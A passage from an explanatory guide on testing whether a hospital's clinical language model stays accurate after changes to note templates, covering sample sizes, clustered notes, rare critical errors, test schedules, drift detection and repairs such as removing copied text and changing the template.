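| 4% | 790 | 350 | 130 |
| 8% | 1,570 | 700 | 250 |
| 12% | 2,350 | 1,050 | 380 |

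The hospital can estimate D from a trial run of about 100 pairs. Some of D comes from random variation between runs, so a setting that makes the model's output more consistent can save a good deal of labelling.

The figures in the table assume no true loss. If the template causes a loss of one percentage point, which a hospital with a three-point margin has said it would accept, 80% power with 8% discordant pairs requires about 1,570 pairs instead of 700. This is a practical reason not to choose a margin close to the loss the hospital expects.

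### Several tests at once

A suite with five tasks or five formats has five chances to fail. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an unharmed model passes all five with a probability of

0.8⁵ = 0.33

So two out of three runs would raise a false alarm. Staff would soon stop taking failures seriously, and might be right to.

Tests that use the same original notes aren't fully independent, so the true figure will probably be somewhat higher than 33%. The hospital can also add cases to each test. For an 80% chance of passing all five, each test needs about 96% power, which takes roughly 1,200 pairs at a D of 8%. Or the hospital can let one or two tests decide the launch and treat failures on the others as warnings that somebody has to investigate. Staff should base the choice on the potential harms, and must make it before they see any results.

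The hospital doesn't need statistical corrections for multiple tests, because requiring the model to pass all five doesn't make it easier for a harmful template to get through. It would need them if passing any one test were enough.

### Notes by the same patient or clinician

The interval formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Notes about one patient often share copied text, so a sentence that misleads the model in one note may mislead it in the next four. Notes by one clinician also tend to share wording. If a doctor always writes the warfarin dose as "one tab", and the new template moves the tablet strength elsewhere, the model could fail on all of that doctor's notes for the same reason.

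For groups of equal size, statisticians estimate the effect with

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of notes in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 400 notes come from 40 clinicians with ten notes each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 400 pairs carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The interval becomes wider by the square root of 1.9. For template B, it grows from between −2.6 and +1.6 to between −3.4 and +2.4, and the model no longer passes.

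The simplest remedy is to spread the cases across more patients and clinicians. With one note per patient and two from each of 200 clinicians, the same correlation would hardly matter. If the hospital has too few clinicians for that, software can calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing clinicians at random, each with all their notes, instead of drawing single notes.

### Rare critical errors

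A template can pass on its average score even when one of the new errors is dangerous. Template B passed with ten lost answers. Nine might be blanks, and the tenth might be a warfarin dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The hospital should therefore list its critical errors in advance. For this task, the list could include a dose at least twice the correct one and a discontinued prescription reported as current.

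The suite is too small to estimate how often critical errors occur. If 400 cases contain no critical error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Across 40,000 notes a year, that would be about 300 errors. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases with no critical error.

A separate set of difficult cases is more useful. Staff can collect or write notes with known traps, such as a copied old dose above a new one, or a plan to stop warfarin next week. If the model makes an error on 5% of notes with a particular trap, testing 60 of them has about a 95% chance of revealing the error at least once. The results don't show how common the error is in ordinary notes, because staff chose the cases for their difficulty.

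A simple pass rule for this set is that if the model is right on the old version of a case but makes a critical error on the new one, the hospital holds the template until a clinician has read the case and somebody has explained the error. The hospital also needs to know about critical errors that occur on both versions, even though the format didn't cause them.

### Quarterly runs and triggered runs

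Most changes to notes happen on a known date, so waiting up to three months after a template launch to test it makes little sense. Known changes should trigger most of the testing, and the quarterly run should catch what those tests miss. The calendar below is a proposal.

| Event | What staff run | When |
|---|---|---|
| New or edited EHR template | All core cases in the new layout, with separate content tests | Before release |
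| Scribe update or new drafting instructions | Simulated visits, then a sample of real drafts | Before the update if the vendor gives notice, otherwise within days |
| New model version, new prompt or new software that prepares notes | All core cases in every current format | Before the switch |
| New quarter | All core cases in every current format, with a batch of new notes | Whether or not anyone knows of a change |
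| New week | 50 core cases, whose answers software compares with last week's | Automatically |

A quarterly run is useful because it can catch changes that nobody announced. If neither the model nor its cases have changed, the run mostly repeats the previous result. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals may not know when a vendor updates a model's weights, the internal values that determine its answers. A clinic may also edit its own template, or a supplier may change how its software removes line breaks.

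With quarterly runs alone, an unannounced change would go unnoticed for up to 13 weeks, and for six or seven on average. The weekly check shortens this delay with little extra work, because it needs no new labels. If an update alters 5% of the model's answers, a check of 50 cases has about a 92% chance of finding at least one difference. Any difference triggers a full run. The check works only if the model normally gives the same answer to the same note, so a hospital with a less consistent model has to allow for the number of answers that usually change without an update.

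No evidence shows that testing every three months is better than testing every two or six. A quarterly schedule fits the reporting calendar of many hospitals and leaves time to label new cases. A hospital could reasonably test more often if its scribe is updated frequently or its model's answers reach patients without review, and less often if it has a stable model and a single template.

Each run should also compare the model's current accuracy with its accuracy when the hospital first approved it. If each run compares accuracy only with the previous quarter's, a model that loses one percentage point every quarter could pass four times in a row despite losing four points over the year.

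### A fixed core and a refreshed part

A suite that never changes becomes less informative. Staff who see the same 30 failures every quarter will adjust the prompt until those cases pass, which may not help with other notes. A vendor that receives the cases might train on them. The hospital's notes also change, so the cases gradually stop resembling current notes.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, make this argument about public medical tests. To avoid the problem, their system generates questions during the test, so a model can't have memorised them. In one experiment, they selected 100 MedQA exam questions for each of 16 models, all of which that model had answered correctly. A second language model then altered each question for up to five rounds, choosing among six methods based on the tested model's earlier answers. It could, for example, add irrelevant but realistic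 sentences, insert an impossible vital sign, or reverse the question to ask which treatment was wrong.

The models ended up answering a median of 94% of the questions wrong. Even the most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. These figures are weak evidence about templates, because the altering model was used to search for failures and one success in up to five rounds was enough. A method that works 60% of the time, about the average for reversing the question, would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 94% of the time. Some of the methods also changed the correct answer, which a format change must not do. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

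Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of questions with marking criteria written by physicians. More than 70% of the time, the six best models violated a criterion they had previously met. The team used cases that were more realistic than exam questions but searched for failures just as deliberately.

A hospital can use fresh test cases without the adversarial search. It could keep the 700 core cases fixed and each quarter add 150 notes from the past three months. Software can also vary the conversions, for example by choosing at random where in the template the dose appears, but a person still has to check that the conversion kept the dose. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on a note, as before, labelling the new notes takes 15 hours of clinician time a quarter.

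Because the fixed cases stay the same, a change in their score must come from the model, the software around it or random variation. The refreshed cases show roughly how the model performs on the notes clinicians write now. With 150 cases, an accuracy of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%.

If the score on the core holds steady but the score on the refreshed notes falls, either the new notes are harder or staff have tuned the system to the core. Running an earlier version of the prompt and model on the new notes can help distinguish these explanations. If the earlier version does just as badly, the notes are probably harder, but if it does better, the tuning may have caused the drop.

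After each quarter, the refreshed cases can move into a pool that staff use to improve prompts, since the next run will have new ones. Those staff shouldn't see the core cases, so someone else has to read the failures on the core cases. That person can tell them the type of error, such as "misses doses in the plan", without sharing the notes.

### Noticing that the notes have changed

The hospital can also monitor the notes themselves without any reference answers. Simple measures are useful, such as the length of each section, the most common headings, and the share of notes from a scribe. A more sensitive method is to train a small classifier to tell this quarter's notes from last quarter's. If its AUROC stays near 0.5, it can't distinguish them. If it reaches 0.8, the notes have changed, but the cause could be a new template or the start of the flu season.

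So it helps to know what changed as well as that something did. In *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026) created artificial shifts using real clinical notes. Because they knew what each shift was, they could check whether an explanation of it was right. They also developed SIReNs, a method that compares two sets of notes and selects representative examples from each. Staff could read a handful of these examples instead of hundreds of random notes.

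SIReNs worked well for prominent binary shifts, where a feature is either present or absent. A new heading would be one such shift. It did poorly on subtler shifts, and it fell well short of a comparison method that had been given the true answer on features that vary continuously. SIReNs can also be used only after somebody has found a difference worth explaining, so it can't replace the counts or the classifier.

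Hospital notes can change so slowly that neither a person nor SIReNs is likely to detect the change from one quarter to the next. In Grattan and colleagues' intensive care unit, for example, the copied share of residents' notes grew by little more than half a percentage point a quarter. Comparing the notes with those from a year or two ago makes a slow change easier to see.

A shift in the notes is a reason to run the suite, but it isn't a failure in itself. A change too small to affect the counts, such as one renamed heading, can still cause errors.

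### The owner and the action on failure

The stress suite needs an owner who can stop a launch. Duke-Margolis (2026), in its guidance on clinical AI risk, calls for governance that defines who owns those risks throughout a tool's life. The suite's owner could be the medication safety pharmacist, with an analyst to run the tests and two clinicians to confirm the reference answers. The leader of the template project would be a poor choice because a failed test would delay that person's project.

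Before the first run, the hospital should write down what it will do if the model fails. If the model fails before a template launch, the hospital can delay the template, change it, or launch it with the model switched off for the affected notes. If it fails after the launch, staff may have to check every dose by hand while somebody finds the cause. The plan should name the people who will do these checks, because a pharmacy with no spare staff could not keep up 500 extra checks a day for long.

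The owner also needs a procedure for exceptions. A hospital may have good reasons to launch a template that narrowly failed, for example if the old one causes worse errors. The record should then include the result, the reason for going ahead, the approver's name and a date for the next test. After a repair, that test should include cases not used to design the repair.

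## Ways to make a model pass, and whether they last

When a model fails a format test, the cause may be the converted note, the template, the software around the model or the model itself. Each needs a different fix, so the hospital has to find the cause first.

### Finding the fault

For each failed pair, staff can work through these checks in order, stopping at the first that explains the error. If the model's answers vary between runs, staff should first repeat the case to rule out chance.

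1. **Conversion.** Compare the two versions of the note. The original gives the warfarin dose as 5 mg, but the converter has written 2.5 mg, and the model has correctly returned 2.5 mg. Staff fix the pair and leave the model alone.
2. **Missing information.** Check whether the real template has a place for the fact. If it lists drugs without doses, no change to the model can recover the dose from that note.
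3. **Parser or prompt.** Look at the exact text the model received and its raw answer. The software that divides the note may have searched for "Medications", missed the new heading "Current meds" and passed on an empty section. Or the prompt may still tell the model to use a section that no longer exists.
4. **Model.** If the model received the dose and a suitable prompt but still answered wrongly, restore one feature of the old note at a time. If the answer becomes right when "warf" changes back to "warfarin", the abbreviation is the likely cause.

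The parser that divides notes into sections is worth checking early. *CNSight* (2025) compared such tools and found that lightweight ones such as MedSpacy did well on free text but worse on structured sentences. A template that replaces paragraphs with structured lines could therefore cause errors before the note reaches the clinical language model.

Buying a larger model is a poor first response. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared 15 models and six prompting strategies on six kinds of medical report. The researchers concluded that the task, including the structure of the report, mattered more than model size or prompting strategy. The study compared different tasks rather than old and new templates, so this is only indirect evidence.

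### Removing template and copied text

If long default passages or copied paragraphs bury the key fact, the hospital can delete them before the model processes the note. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, TRACE, that does this.

Epic's Clarity database records which templates and earlier notes contributed to a note, but not which characters came from each. TRACE identifies those characters by comparing each source with the finished note. It finds the longest stretch of text the two share, then repeats the search in the text on either side. It ignores matches shorter than 50 characters, deletes template text and keeps the first copy of any copied text.

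A second module works without those records. It splits notes into sentences and paragraphs and ignores any shorter than 50 characters. It deletes passages that appear in more than five patients' notes. If a passage recurs only within one patient's notes, it keeps only the first copy.

In the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. It removed 24–31% in three more specialised groups of Stanford patients, and 12% in MIMIC-III, where only the second module could run. Two physicians reviewed samples of the removed text without knowing how the researchers had selected them. They judged that clinicians had written 0.3–6.6% of this text themselves, but couldn't determine the origin of another 7–16%.

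Cahoon and colleagues then compared results on the original and shortened notes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and predicted survival. For the other predictions, the researchers trained classifiers on numerical representations of the notes.

| Task | Measure | Change with TRACE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting 13 facts about liver transplant patients | Average F1 | +0.004 | −0.005 to +0.013 |
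| Extracting 7 facts about births | Average F1 | −0.009 | −0.023 to +0.004 |
| Predicting heavy bleeding after birth | AUROC | +0.005 | −0.003 to +0.013 |
| Predicting readmission, Stanford | AUROC | 0.000 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| Predicting readmission, MIMIC-III | AUROC | −0.003 | −0.015 to +0.008 |
| Predicting five-year survival | F1 | −0.011 | −0.032 to +0.007 |

All these results passed the researchers' non-inferiority test, which required ruling out a loss of 0.05 or more. But Cahoon and colleagues report that they chose that margin after seeing the first results, so passing the test is weak evidence by itself. The intervals are more informative. They show that every row in the table would still have passed with a margin of 0.04, but that extraction from the birth records and survival prediction would have failed with a margin of 0.02.

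TRACE also changed which patients were flagged, even though the AUROCs stayed stable. For Stanford readmissions, it raised by 25% the odds of flagging a patient who was later readmitted, but lowered by 23% the odds of correctly clearing one who wasn't. A model that had cleared 80% of the patients who weren't readmitted would now clear about 75%. For heavy bleeding, TRACE led to more missed cases and fewer false alarms. A hospital that adopts TRACE may therefore need to reset its alert thresholds.

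Cahoon and colleagues suggest that removing template text could make models more robust to template changes, but they didn't test this. The 50-character rule limits the protection, because a renamed heading, a checkbox or the sentence "Transition nurse notified" from the earlier readmission example would usually be too short to remove. "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally, no wheezes, rales or rhonchi" is long enough and common enough for TRACE to delete, even if the doctor listened to the patient's lungs. The researchers acknowledge that the second module may remove relevant examination findings.

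Putting TRACE in front of a classifier that a hospital trained locally on full notes is also risky, because the shortened notes are another new format for that classifier. The researchers trained new classifiers on the shortened notes, so their results don't show how an existing one would perform.

Processing the existing notes of about three million patients costs an estimated $13,403. Cahoon and colleagues project net savings of $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model. They assume one query per visit or hospital stay, with the model processing the patient's whole record each time. Some hospitals may therefore adopt TRACE to save money, and would need to run the stress suite first.

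### Correcting notes before extraction

Another repair is to have a language model tidy each note and put it under standard headings before extraction. In *Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this with the 1,618 neurology notes from their earlier standardization study. They then ran Doc2Hpo, which searches for symptoms and signs by matching text strings, on the original and corrected notes.

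F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.61. F1, introduced earlier as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can also be written in counts:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of correct terms found, FP (false positives) the number of wrong terms returned, and FN (false negatives) the number of correct terms missed. The article's text gives F1 and recall, which are enough to estimate these counts per 100 terms in the reference list.

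| Notes | Found | Missed | Wrongly returned | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | 39 | about 144 | 0.40 |
| Corrected | 68 | 32 | about 55 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from fewer false positives. This may be because Doc2Hpo looks for negations only within a sentence, so better punctuation could help it link "no" to the right symptom.

The reference list is a weakness because GPT-4o both corrected the notes and proposed the terms for the list, which people then reviewed. If GPT-4o misread an abbreviation the same way both times, the error would count as a success. Doc2Hpo also depends heavily on exact wording, so a clinical language model that already interprets most abbreviations correctly would probably gain less from the corrections.

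Correction could give a hospital's old and new notes the same layout, which is its main attraction when the template changes. The researchers didn't test this with two templates. They reviewed 100 corrected notes and found no invented content, which by the earlier formula rules out an error rate above about 3%. In the earlier study, however, completeness received the lowest of five quality ratings, 4.04 out of 5. Hier and colleagues also warned in that study that a language model has limited ability to recognise outdated copied text and can't resolve an abbreviation without enough context.

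Correcting a note took about ten seconds and cost about half a cent, so 40,000 notes would cost about $200. Checking facts would cost more, because the correcting model can introduce errors and needs to be tested in the stress suite too.

### Training on one note in several styles

A hospital that trains its own model can change the training data instead. In 2023, Feder, Wald and colleagues, in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, addressed a form of confounding by provenance in which a model learns to recognise a doctor's style instead of the patient's condition. They proposed training on each note as several clinicians would have written it, with the same correct answer each time. For N notes and K clinicians, training minimises

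(1 / NK) · Σᵢ Σ꜀ loss(f(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where xᵢ(c) is note i in clinician c's style, yᵢ is the right answer and f is the model. Every style now appears with every patient, so style no longer helps to predict the answer.

HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes* describes the method as asking a language model how a note would look if another doctor had written it. The main clinical experiment instead altered numerical representations of the notes. The researchers matched patients who had similar medications and lab results and the same clinician early in their stay, but whose discharge summaries different clinicians wrote. They took the change from one patient's earlier note to the discharge summary and added it to the other patient's earlier note. They were again using difference-in-differences, here to estimate the summary that the other clinician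 would have written.

Small BERT-type models were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on a separate collection of hospital notes. On those notes, the method raised precision in finding clinical conditions by more than seven percentage points and recall by more than eight. It produced no such gain on MIMIC-III itself, so a hospital that tested only on familiar notes could wrongly conclude that the method was useless.

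Simply asking a language model for more training examples helped much less on the unfamiliar notes. In a similar experiment with restaurant reviews, it reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80. Careless rewriting can also introduce false information. Feder and colleagues give the example of a clinician who always records blood pressure. A model imitating this clinician's style could add a false reading to another patient's note, so the researchers gave the model that patient's actual data.

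Later work concentrates on this danger. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, show an invented note in which a style rewrite turned "fever" into "high fever". In their method, a small clinical model first marks the medical terms, and a general model then rewrites the note with instructions to preserve them. If the small model marks a share r of the critical terms, the general model alters a marked term with probability ε and it alters an unmarked one with probability p, then the expected share of altered terms is at most

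r·ε + (1 − r)·p

With r at 90%, ε at 1% and p at 10%, marking lowers the share from 10% to 1.9%. The formula doesn't cover facts that the rewriting adds. The researchers report fewer invented facts and better predictions on tasks from MIMIC-III, but a hospital would still have to check a sample of the rewritten notes.

*ReToP* (2026) trains the rewriter together with the predictor, so that the rewriter learns which versions of a record help prediction. The paper reports that AUROC rose by up to 23% and that the rewriter also works on data from outside its training set, although the predictor needs some further training. However, if the predictor relies on a misleading local cue, training them together could encourage the rewriter to emphasise that cue.

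Retraining requires labelled notes, computing time and a new validation, and it isn't available for many commercial models. If the template has also changed the list of possible answers, the prompted or hybrid approaches that Villena and colleagues tested may be quicker.

### Changing the template

The template is often the easiest thing to fix, especially before its launch. A hospital can keep the old heading names, place key facts before the imported results, and use full names and units. It can also choose one name for each measurement and one way to separate values. Nguyen and colleagues point out that clinical notes may call oxygen saturation "O2sat" or "SpO2" and separate values with commas or colons.

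For a critical fact such as the warfarin dose, the template can include a structured field that software retrieves without a language model. Clinicians then have to fill in the field, and it can contradict the free text. A default value would be especially risky. In the falls example, removing the default "no" and adding a "not asked" option would separate the 400 patients nobody asked from those who denied falling.

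The evidence for these repairs is indirect and comes from experiments on wording and from errors after moves between hospitals. The repairs help every model that processes the notes, as well as human readers. They last until somebody edits the template again, so its change record should list the headings and fields that models depend on. If the error starts in a scribe's draft, the scribe should be repaired, for example by adding a check of each statement against the transcript.

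### Checking the old format again

Any fix to a model, its prompt or its software can break answers that were previously right, so staff should rerun the old-format cases and compare the results with the original accuracy. In this invented example, the pass margin is three percentage points and the sample is large enough to ignore random variation.

| Version | Old format | New format | Gap between formats | Loss from the original 94% |
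|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 94% | 88% | 6 | 6 |
| Repair A | 91% | 90% | 1 | 4 |
| Repair B | 94% | 92% | 2 | 2 |

Repair A has the smaller gap, but mainly because it made the model perform worse on the old format. Extracting a patient's account into fixed fields had the same effect in the patient-voice experiment described earlier. If the hospital compared the two formats only after each repair, it would choose the wrong repair.

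Average accuracy can also hide how many answers changed. When Singh and colleagues had models rewrite patients' accounts before answering, accuracy on those accounts rose by 3.9 percentage points, but about a fifth of the previously correct answers became wrong. That is roughly 11 in every 100 questions, so the rewriting must have corrected about 15. A hospital should therefore check the newly wrong answers for critical errors.

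If a repair improves the model's performance on the new format but worsens it on the old one, the hospital can limit the repair to notes from the new template. The hospital then needs a reliable way to identify those notes when the model runs, and staff have to maintain two versions of the system.

### Tuning to the suite

A serious objection to this process is that staff can keep trying repairs until one passes. Suppose they test 20 prompts on 100 cases each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 94%. If the errors are independent, there is about a 69% chance that at least one prompt scores 98% or more. Prompts tested on the same cases tend to make the same errors, which lowers that chance, but the best score will still tend to overstate the prompt's true accuracy.

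Held-out cases, such as the core cases hidden from prompt writers, address part of the problem if the writers choose a single version of the prompt before the test. But if those cases use the same template as the notes used for the repair, a prompt that names that template's exact headings can pass and then fail on the next template.

The suite therefore also needs unseen formats. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a study of childhood appendicitis, created an alternative test format by splitting a templated note in two, swapping the parts and having a language model rewrite the result. A hospital could do the same, or reserve a real template from another department. The reserved template is probably the better test, because notes rewritten by one language model may all share its style.

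The last check uses real notes written after the launch. Suppose the repaired model is right on 94% of 700 converted notes but only 88% of 150 live ones. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 percentage points, so the gap is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The live patients may be harder cases, or clinicians may be using the template in ways the conversion didn't imitate, such as leaving boxes untouched.

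Even a genuine repair can stop working. A vendor's update may change how a model follows a prompt, and doctors may write differently once they know that software will tidy their notes. Hier and colleagues raise the second possibility in their article on correction and recommend checking F1 periodically. The quarterly suite can do this if it tests the system with each repair in place.

### When to stop repairing

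Some failures call for a delay or a withdrawal instead. The rules below are a proposal.

- **Delay the template** if it drops a fact that clinicians or models need, or if the model fails and staff can't cover its work by hand.
- **Restrict the model** if the errors are confined to notes that software can identify. If the model processes 40,000 notes a year and a fifth use the new template, staff would have to check about 150 a week. At two minutes each, that takes five hours.
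- **Withdraw the model from the task** if it makes critical errors that nobody would catch, if the affected notes can't be separated from the rest, or if no repair has passed by a deadline set in advance.

Withdrawing the model also has risks, because people miss facts in long notes too. If staff can check a sample by hand, the hospital should compare their errors with the model's before assuming that manual work is safer. If the model's errors are critical, the hospital should switch it off during the comparison.

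Switching off the model doesn't correct the answers it has already given. Wrong doses may remain in a table that pharmacists use, and missed diagnoses may keep patients off a recall list. The hospital therefore needs a record of every note the model has processed since the change, with the model's answer and the system version, so that staff can find and recheck the affected answers.
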